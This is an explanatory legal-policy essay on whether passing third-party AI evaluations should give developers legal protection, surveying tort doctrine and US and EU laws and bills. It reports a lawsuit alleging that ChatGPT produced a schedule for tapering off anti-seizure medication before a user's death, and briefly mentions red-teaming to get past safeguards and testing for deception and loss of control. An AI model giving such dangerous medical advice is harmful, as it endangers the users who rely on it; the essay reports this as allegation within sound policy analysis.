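# Should third-party evaluations earn AI developers a legal safe harbour?

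## What is a safe harbour, and what would it protect an AI developer from?

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes legal liability for anyone who meets stated conditions. Under some recent laws and bills, an AI developer that lets an outside body test its model or inspect its safety practices gets some protection if someone later sues over harm the model caused. Supporters hope this will lead developers to have their models tested more thoroughly, while opponents expect it to produce paperwork and leave injured people with fewer remedies.

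In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that the company's chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If, hypothetically, an independent body had evaluated the model before release and passed it, should that change what the parents must prove, or what they can recover?

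Developers have practical reasons to care about the answer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week.

### What the victim must prove

Private suits of this kind mostly fall under tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from whoever harmed them. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges have made most of it. Plaintiffs often allege several torts in the same suit. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports three new suits in San Francisco whose claims include both negligence and product liability.

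Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The parents would have to show that OpenAI owed their daughter a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her death, and that courts compensate that kind of loss. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that everyone owes this duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. So developers can already be liable for negligence without any AI statute.

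A developer can also dispute the other elements. In suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Passing an outside evaluation wouldn't settle an argument like that. Causation can also be hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

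Under product liability, the victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this area of law as a mixture of strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant was careless, and tests that resemble negligence. The mixture varies from state to state, though people often call all of it strict liability. Software may also not count as a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, the most common answer in the few relevant cases seemed to be that it does not unless it comes inside a physical product. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI now argues in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product.

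Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks negligence should be the main basis for AI developers' liability. It is flexible enough for models with many uses, and it covers conduct that product liability handles badly, such as a developer's internal use of a model it has never sold.

### How a court decides what reasonable care was

Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Fathom, an organisation that sponsored a California safe-harbour bill, says risky conduct is negligent only if the risk is objectively unreasonable. A judge or jury decides this without a formula, by considering what the developer knew, what precautions it could have taken, what experts think of those precautions, and what other developers do.

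Outside evaluation already counts as evidence in negligence cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that falling below an industry safety standard is strong evidence of negligence, and that breaking a statute meant to prevent the harm can be conclusive. Compliance is weaker evidence in a developer's favour, because courts typically treat obeying regulations as necessary but not enough to show reasonable care.

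California's model jury instructions are lopsided in the same way. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a plaintiff who proves that the defendant broke a law, and that the violation was a substantial factor in the harm, gets a finding of negligence unless the defendant had an excuse. If the defendant obeyed the law, the jurors still have to decide whether the defendant was negligent. A draft instruction from the Judicial Council quotes an earlier case's rule that compliance "does not prove the absence of negligence".

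Following industry custom is a limited defence, because a whole industry can lag behind. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation*, a California Court of Appeal case that reached the state's Supreme Court in 2018, the plaintiffs blamed an accident on Toyota's decision to offer stability control only as an option on its 2005 Tundra pickup. They asked the judge to exclude any comparison with competitors' trucks. According to the law firm Severson's summary of the ruling, a manufacturer in a design-defect case generally can't use industry custom to show that it acted reasonably or that its design was safe. Jurors may hear about custom when they weigh the design's risks against its benefits, but it doesn't bind them. Courts are a little more open to evidence of custom in negligence cases. In *Dincau v. Tamayose* (1982), which the legal research service Alexi excerpts, a California appeals court approved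 telling jurors that they could consider custom but that it was "not necessarily controlling".

So OpenAI could probably show a jury hearing the negligence claim that its model passed. The parents could answer that the evaluators never asked the model about medication, or that they set a low bar. The Consumer Attorneys of California made a similar argument against SB 813, a 2025 bill to protect models certified by an approved private body. They wrote that a company can already argue that it fulfilled its duty by meeting good standards, and that injured people shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier's standards are inadequate. Their letter appears in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's hearing. A good evaluation already earns the developer some credit, and any safe harbour has to improve on that.

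### Six legal effects, from strongest to weakest

A legislature can give a passed evaluation more weight than it has now, or less.

| Legal effect | Who must prove what | What the victim can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The developer shows that the protection covers it. Proof that it was careless makes no difference. | Nothing, unless the claim fits an exception such as intentional misconduct |
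| Affirmative defence | The victim proves the ordinary claim. The developer proves the fact named in the statute, such as a valid certificate. | Nothing if the defence is complete, a reduced sum if it is partial, full damages if the developer's proof fails |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The developer proves that it passed. The court then assumes reasonable care until the victim brings enough evidence against it. | Full damages if the victim overcomes the presumption and proves the rest of the claim; otherwise nothing in negligence |
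| Admissible evidence | The victim proves carelessness as usual. Either side may use the evaluation. | Full damages |
| Reduced penalties | The victim or the state proves its case. The developer then points to the evaluation to lower the punishment. | Full compensation, but perhaps smaller punitive damages |
| No effect | The victim proves the ordinary claim, and the evaluation changes nothing. | Full damages |

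An affirmative defence may protect a developer almost as much as immunity does if it is easy to prove. The March 2025 text of SB 813 created an affirmative defence that required a defendant to prove only that the model or application held a certificate at the time of the injury. The sole exception was intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company buys a certified self-driving application, notices serious safety problems, puts the cars on the street anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The family could recover from neither the company nor the developer, because ignoring a known danger is not the same as intending a death. If the developer instead had to show that it had acted on everything the evaluator found, a trial could still be needed to decide whether it had.

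Immunity also often lets a developer end a case before the victim's lawyers see its internal documents, which contain most of the evidence about how careful the developer was.

After objections, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with admissible evidence that the court finds contrary to it. Read literally, this is a low obstacle, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to produce evidence of carelessness. The presumption would matter mainly where the victim has little evidence beyond what the model did. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let such plaintiffs reach a jury when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, even with no further proof of carelessness, and a presumption of due care would make that harder. A legislature could also strengthen the presumption by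 requiring clear and convincing evidence to defeat it. But strict product liability does not depend on carelessness, so the epilepsy victim's parents might keep that claim whatever the evaluator had found.

The law now treats an evaluation roughly as admissible evidence, which can hurt the developer as easily as help it. A report warning that the model gives dangerous dosing advice would be close to the best evidence the parents could find. People harmed by AI often struggle to prove, or even to notice, that a system was responsible. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, suggests that audits and similar records can help them trace the cause.

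Reduced penalties matter most when the government sues. Fines and punitive damages exist to punish, so lowering them does not reduce the victim's compensation. Reduced penalties therefore do little for a developer whose main fear is a large compensation award.

A clean evaluation could also have no effect on liability, either because a legislature chose that rule or because of the kind of claim. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and a clean evaluation would be no defence to such a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts are quite hesitant to extend the list of such activities.

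### What the evaluator examines

A third-party evaluation is a test or assessment of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by a body that is neither the developer nor controlled by it. The term covers very different kinds of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or an organisation, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims, and the frontier audits they propose would include both evaluation and verification, with deep access to non-public information.

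Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use "third party" more narrowly in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They distinguish third parties from "second-party" contractors and value their lack of commercial ties to developers. A firm that the developer pays but does not control would fail that test. Whether a safe harbour should accept such a firm's verdict is one of the harder design questions.

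Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. They measure capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. In red-teaming, they act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, participation was voluntary, and companies frequently updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again. These updates would matter a lot under a rule like SB 813's, where protection depends on a certificate being valid on the day of the injury, because the model that caused the injury might differ from the one that passed the evaluation.

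Auditing a company is closer to what accountants do. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, which typically says what dangerous capabilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. An auditor checking compliance reads records and interviews staff to find out whether the company ran the tests and responded to the results as it promised. A developer with a weak framework can pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model, while one with a harmless model can fail because it skipped a step. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own promises. They found little auditing of this sort in 2025. One example is a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of the developer Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits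 to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

In court, test results would bear mainly on whether the model was defective, and an audit mainly on whether the company was careful. Neither would help much if the evaluator had examined a different risk from the one in the case. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies only partly covered harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence and the facilitation of self-harm, and that California's and New York's frontier AI laws left those harms out. Yet Ramakrishnan's own example of a harm allegedly caused by foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, is chatbot-induced suicide. A developer could pass an evaluation of its defences against bioweapons and cyberattacks, then use that result to defend itself in a case about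 a suicide or a tapering schedule. To prevent this, a legislature would have to limit the protection to the risks the evaluator examined.

### The other safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for a separate proposal, which would protect outside researchers from the companies whose models they test. Leading developers' terms of service forbid much of this testing, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so researchers who look for flaws risk a ban or a lawsuit. American laws against unauthorised computer access and against circumventing copy protection give companies possible grounds to sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator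 plagiarised.

The proposed safe harbour for researchers consists of two voluntary promises from companies. The legal promise is not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows set rules for disclosing flaws, which usually means reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details private for about 90 days. The technical promise is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if they are suspended anyway. The company should not be the sole judge of good faith. Criminal law would still apply, since a company can't waive it. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. They warn in a footnote that it should not be confused with protection for developers.

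Confusing a safe harbour for researchers with one for developers would be a serious mistake. A company that grants researchers a safe harbour gives up its own right to sue, whereas a legislature that grants one to developers takes away some or all of that right from injured people without their agreement. When the NTIA invited public comments on AI accountability, only a small minority of respondents discussed safe harbours. Some of them doubted that developers and other AI companies should have one, while a number favoured protecting researchers and perhaps some auditors.

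## Which laws and bills give developers legal credit for outside evaluation?

California's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a bill giving certified AI models a near-complete legal shield. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such shield. Its one remaining sentence about lawsuits makes an audit relevant to a case but not decisive. Connecticut passed a more detailed rule in May 2026, but it also deals only with evidence.

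Stronger measures that would protect developers from injured people's claims are still only proposals. Under two of them, the federal RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444, a developer could qualify without an outside evaluation by publishing documents about its own model. Several legislators who want outside evaluation have chosen to require it instead of rewarding it.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

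The bill's first version relied on private certifiers, which it called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). To become an MRO, an organisation would send California's attorney general a plan explaining how it would audit developers, how it would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and which model updates would require a new certificate. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it, and had to approve at least one applicant. Approval would last three years. Each MRO would audit its own independence from the industry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify, including itself.

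A valid certificate defeated any injury or property claim except one for intentional misconduct, whoever the defendant was. A coalition that included Tech Equity and the Children's Advocacy Institute told the committee that the defence would hold even if the attorney general had begun to revoke the MRO's approval and the MRO had begun to withdraw the certificate.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, trade associations for the companies the bill was meant to shield, opposed it alongside the trial lawyers and consumer groups. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" lacked objective criteria, that the attorney general's office was the wrong body to judge technical expertise, and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying organisations. TechNet preferred to build on existing standards bodies such as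 the International Organization for Standardization. The committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals in support.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. The amendment also narrowed the protection to suits against developers, so the certificate would not protect a hospital or taxi company that deployed a certified model. The presumption was still the bill's central feature when the Senate Appropriations Committee took up the bill that May.

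CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official digests of successive versions, shows that the 2025 text included the presumption and the rewrite that followed deleted it. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the version of 5 January 2026 instead required a state agency to set up an AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom remained the sponsor, and the Senate passed the bill 31–7.

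The Assembly changed the bill twice more. In its analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a seven-member commission that would publish two levels of standards. The minimum standard would test whether a system met California law, and the advanced standard whether it went substantially further. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge technical standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Later amendments removed the commission and the two levels, and gave a smaller role to the state's Government Operations Agency. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 30 August, 37 to 0.

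The July amendments added the sentence about lawsuits. The Assembly committee listed it among several changes made in response to "stakeholder feedback" but did not name the stakeholders.

### What the California law does in court

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, applies to any action alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. In such a case, the fact that someone has performed an audit under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption. The parents in the epilepsy case would have to prove the same things as before and could recover the same amount.

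The sentence may still have a small effect. In a negligence claim, it mostly restates existing law, since a jury can already hear about a good evaluation. It could matter more in a design-defect claim, where California courts may admit or exclude evidence of industry custom, depending on why a party offers it. A developer could argue that the legislature has now made a recognised audit relevant under any legal theory. No court has considered that argument because the law has not yet taken effect; Senator McNerney's office gives the effective date as 1 January.

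The sentence is also broader than a developer might like. It refers to the fact that an audit took place, whether or not the model passed, so a victim could use it to introduce an audit that found a fault the company then ignored. The July draft covered audits performed "on the system or model", but the final text omits those words, so an audit of the company's internal procedures seems to count even if nobody tested the model. The auditor also doesn't have to be an IVO, provided the audit follows a standard identified under the law.

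The sentence cannot apply until the agency identifies such a standard, which may not happen for some time. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria for IVOs, and it must convene working groups to help identify standards.

The law also gives developers modest protection by not creating liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". California juries can treat the violation of a safety law as negligence in itself, and this wording presumably prevents plaintiffs from using a missed IVO standard the same way. Plaintiffs could still offer the failure as one piece of evidence.

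California's law doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state, and McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. Published accounts conflict on this and other points, partly because the bill changed so often. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", and the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California among states "imposing" an auditing framework. GovBuddy's summary still describes the abandoned commission, on the same page as an enacted text that doesn't contain it. The law gives developers a very weak legal incentive to volunteer, because a developer that does so gets only an assessment it can advertise and evidence that may count for or against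 it.

### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day to regulate auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A red-teaming exercise that explores what a model will do, without reference to a particular state law, appears to fall outside it.

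AB 1405 does not change a developer's liability, but it could affect what evidence is available to a court. Each audit report must set out the audit's scope and results, describe suitable remedies for any deficiencies, and state whether the company followed its own safety protocols, if the audit covered them. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

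The account of limitations might be the most useful part for a plaintiff. If a registered auditor had examined OpenAI's safeguards for medical conversations before the epilepsy victim used ChatGPT, the report might show that the auditor never received the relevant test results, or ran out of time before reaching medication advice. The parents' lawyers would still have to obtain the report through the court, because the auditor's duty is to give it to the company, not to publish it.

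The law also requires auditors to be independent. An auditor may not review its own earlier work for the company, and the people doing the audit may not negotiate for a job there during the audit. Someone who had material responsibility for the audited subject as the company's employee must wait 12 months before joining an audit of it. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final text omits that rule. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their profession's standards. The agency can remove a registered auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem.

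The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405, the auditor registration bill. They called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked settled procedures, professional rules and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee took this as a reason to build the framework. It is also an argument against giving developers strong legal protection for an audit before that framework exists.

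### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut kept more of SB 813's original idea. Its rule is one section of a long AI statute that also covers companion chatbots and AI in employment, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030 and may approve up to five IVOs.

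For each risk it intends to check, an applicant must propose a definition of an acceptable level of risk, measurable metrics, target levels, and a way of checking that verified models continue to meet those targets. The department and the IVO then sign a memorandum specifying which harms the programme covers. The IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended purpose, or the setting in which people use it, and for suspending the verification if necessary. These procedures at least address changes a developer makes after a model has passed, though whether a routine update is "material" could be disputed.

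Evidence of verification is then admissible in a private suit over personal injury or property damage, but only to the extent that the suit concerns a specific harm within the approved scope. If the epilepsy victim's parents had sued OpenAI in Connecticut under this rule, the jury could have considered a verification covering dangerous medical advice, but not one covering only cyberattacks. It could have given that evidence as much or as little weight as it chose.

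Verification is inadmissible in enforcement actions by the attorney general and state agencies, and it creates no presumption, inference or defence in those actions. A developer could therefore show a jury its verification when an injured customer sues, but not when the state sues over the same model.

The developer mainly gains certainty that the jury in an injury case will hear about the verification, which a judge might otherwise have excluded. But it may lose the use of that evidence in other cases, because Connecticut's statute makes it admissible "solely" in private suits for injury or property damage. The pilot also invites IVOs to verify protection against data privacy harms, yet a developer sued over a privacy breach that caused neither injury nor property damage apparently couldn't use the result, even though ordinary evidence law might have allowed it.

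A developer loses the benefit of the rule if it acts wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misrepresents information to the IVO, or fails to carry out a correction that the IVO required. The last condition gives an IVO leverage. For example, a developer that ignores an IVO's instruction to fix how a model discusses drug doses can't later present itself to a jury as verified.

The statute clearly aims to stop a reckless developer from using its verification as evidence, but the drafting is imprecise. It states that the provisions of the admissibility rule "shall not apply" to that developer, rather than that the verification is inadmissible. Those provisions include the ban on using verification against the state. Read literally, this would replace the whole rule with ordinary evidence law, which might let some of the evidence back in. A court would probably prefer the reading that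 punishes misconduct.

The department may also suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified causes the harm that its programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the programme. The first version of SB 813 was stricter, allowing revocation whenever a certified model caused a significant harm.

The department has to evaluate the pilot and recommend legislation by 31 December 2028, eighteen months after it starts. By then it should know whether companies have joined and whether IVOs have met their targets. It will probably know much less about how juries treat verification, since a model would have to be verified and then hurt someone, and the resulting lawsuit would have to reach trial, all within that time.

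An earlier version of the Connecticut bill went further, but for businesses using AI rather than developers. The Connecticut General Assembly's summary of that version describes a safe harbour programme that would have given these businesses certain protections under the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws, and a chance to correct violations, if they followed approved guidelines. The programme was in section 37, which in the enacted law covers state agencies' inventories of their AI systems.

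### Virginia and Ohio

Virginia has only ordered a study of an IVO framework, though WilmerHale counts it as another state that has one. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework would be feasible and what effects it would have.

An earlier and more ambitious bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), was introduced in January. It would have licensed IVOs and limited each licence to the risks for which the state found the applicant's plan adequate. An IVO would have had to revoke verification if a developer refused to cooperate with monitoring or failed to make corrections. But the bill would not have given developers any legal advantage in court.

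Ohio also has an IVO proposal, HB 628. In a 2026 letter opposing SB 813, TechNet cited HB 628 and Connecticut's pilot as part of a growing patchwork. It argued that a developer operating across the country could face several definitions of best practice, some of them technically incompatible. Any state safe harbour would have the same problem, because a developer releases one model nationwide, and a certificate that protected it in an Ohio court might give it little protection in a California one. Connecticut's evaluation of its pilot must recommend legislation for reciprocity with other states.

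### Protection without an outside evaluation

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would give developers immunity from civil suits over errors their AI products make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model and the model's limits, and a model specification, which sets out how it intends the model to behave. It would also have to document known failures and keep the documents up to date. Developers would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

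The reasoning behind the RISE Act is that a professional who understands a tool's weaknesses can guard against them and should be responsible to the client if something goes wrong. That reasoning has some force when a neurologist checks a tapering schedule before giving it to a patient, but none when a patient asks a chatbot directly, and the bill would not affect the epilepsy suit. It would also leave the developer's description of its own model largely unverified. Without an outside evaluation, an error in the model card may be discovered only after someone is hurt.

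Illinois's SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by frontier models, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a merely negligent developer could still be protected. Oddly, a developer that had published its reports could avoid liability if its negligence killed 100 people but would remain fully liable if it killed one.

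OpenAI backed the bill and later disavowed it. Anthropic opposed it. Both companies then supported a quite different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits.

Texas has enacted a defence that applies only to claims brought by the state. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and forbids a short list of intentional abuses, such as developing an AI system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Private individuals can't sue under the act. A company that the attorney general accuses of a violation has a defence if it discovered the violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from other people. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and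 Technology, a federal agency.

The Texas defence helps a company that finds a problem through testing, whereas every version of SB 813 would have helped a developer whose model passed an MRO's certification. Companies in Texas therefore have less reason to fear testing, because a bad result no longer gives the state an easy case. However, the company can do the testing itself, and the defence does not help it in a tort suit. It is also hard to say how often a company will discover its own violation by red-teaming, since the Act mostly punishes intentional conduct.

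### Making evaluation compulsory

A government that can require evaluations doesn't need to offer developers legal protection to persuade them to have one. Illinois chose to require them in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop. According to the Assembly committee's account of the bill, developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports any material departures from the law and assesses the company's internal controls. State officials can read the full reports, and the public gets a summary.

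Early versions of SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, required an annual independent audit, as did bills on health care and companion chatbots, according to the Assembly committee. In each case, the audit requirement was removed or the bill failed. But on 10 September 2026, the day after signing SB 813, Newsom signed SB 1119. WilmerHale reports that it requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots that interact with minors, and lets children sue if a violation causes them actual harm. This combination of a compulsory audit and a new right to sue is nearly the reverse of the bargain that SB 813 first proposed.

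In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Assembly committee explains that the draft would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed IVO and undergo verification twice a year. The IVO would have access to unredacted records and staff, and would check whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its safety framework was adequate. A new federal centre could refer problems to the US attorney general. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July 2026, would also require the largest developers to undergo IVO assessment. It sets rules for paying evaluators and gives them some immunity.

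Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In 2024 it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it was too early to say what standards models should meet. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of models above a computing-power threshold and for the government to be able to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

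The Assembly committee quotes a framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay. It would give evaluators the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. Evaluators would publish their own view of the risk, would be largely free to criticise the developer, and could have no financial interest in it. The quoted terms require evaluation but do not offer the developer protection from lawsuits in return. Anthropic later circulated its own federal bill, in October 2026.

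None of this settles how a legally required audit should count in a private lawsuit. The developer will still want to tell the jury that it passed, and the victim will want to show what the auditor missed. The ordinary rules of evidence apply to both claims unless a statute provides otherwise.

### European law

European Union law rewards some forms of assessment, mainly in developers' dealings with regulators, but a developer can't defeat a civil claim by showing that an outside body evaluated its model. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards can be presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can also rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Signatories to the code commit to independent outside evaluations, with exceptions, and the European Commission must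 take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These commitments may therefore reduce a developer's fine, but they don't affect a victim's compensation.

The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product, whereas American courts still disagree about whether software is one. A victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not that the developer was careless. That alone makes an evaluation much less useful to a developer, since evidence that it took great care doesn't rebut a claim that its product was unsafe.

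Like American negligence law, the directive gives more weight to breaking a safety requirement than to complying with one. A court considers relevant safety requirements when judging whether a product was defective, so evidence of compliance can help the defendant. If the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes a defect. The court does not presume that a product was safe because it complied.

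A voluntary evaluation would give a developer limited help with two of the directive's defences. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a voluntary evaluation imposes none. In most circumstances, it can also escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available, so a clean evaluation would be some evidence for this defence but wouldn't be enough to establish it.

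Evaluation reports may also help claimants. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. A report warning of dangerous medical advice would be an obvious request. Each country's own law still governs claims based on carelessness, since the Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI liability directive.

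### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Trigger | Legal effect | Exclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Certificate from an approved private body, valid at the time of injury | Complete defence for developers, deployers and users against injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct | Replaced by amendment |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | The same certificate | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Deployers and users; contrary evidence defeats the presumption | Removed in the 2026 rewrite |
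| California SB 813, as enacted | An audit under a standard identified through the law, whatever its result | Relevant to a suit but not conclusive | None stated | Signed 9 September 2026; agency criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Verification by one of up to five approved IVOs | Admissible in private injury and property suits, within the approved scope | Wilful, wanton or reckless conduct; material misrepresentation; uncorrected faults; no use in state enforcement | Enacted May 2026; pilot runs July 2027 to June 2030 |
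| Federal RISE Act | Publishing a model card, a specification and known failures | Immunity for errors made while a professional uses the product for a client | Recklessness and wilful misconduct; direct use by consumers | Introduced June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishing safety and transparency reports | Protection from liability for critical harms | Intentional or reckless conduct; smaller harms | Proposed; OpenAI withdrew its support |
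| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Discovering a violation through testing, feedback or a qualifying internal review | Defence against state enforcement | No effect on private tort suits | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developing large frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Duty to undergo an annual outside audit | Smaller developers | Signed July 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Being among the largest developers | Duty to undergo assessment by an IVO | Smaller developers | Proposed July 2026 |
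| EU Product Liability Directive | Compliance with relevant safety requirements | The court may weigh it when deciding whether a product was defective; no defence based on an evaluation | Breaking a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption of defect | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

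## Would a legal shield lead developers to test more or less?

A legal shield makes a developer test more thoroughly only if the developer must pass a demanding evaluation to get the shield and wouldn't have paid for that evaluation anyway. If an undemanding one is enough, the shield can reduce testing, because a developer that tested carefully out of fear of lawsuits no longer needs to. So the effect depends partly on how much testing developers would do under present law and on what stops them from doing more.

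### Why developers might test too little now

A developer can't look up how much testing the law of negligence requires, because a jury decides that only after an injury. Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this is a poor way to govern the companies building the most capable models. He points out that most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, so few produce a precedent, and that juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. He expects judges and juries with no particular expertise to write the first substantive standards for AI, on whatever subjects the early cases raise.

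*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that a vague standard can make companies either careless or too cautious. The work led to a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

Suppose a developer expects its model to cause $20m of harm and sees a 30% chance that a jury would find it careless. It therefore expects to pay $6m in damages. Another $1m of testing would reduce the expected harm only to $19.5m, but would impress a jury enough to cut the chance of liability to 20%. Expected damages would fall by $2.1m to $3.9m, so the developer would spend $1m to prevent $0.5m of harm. Now suppose the extra testing would reduce the expected harm to $18m but would hardly affect the jury, so that the chance of liability would fall only to 29%. Expected damages would fall by just $0.78m, so the developer would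 skip $1m of testing that would have prevented $2m of harm.

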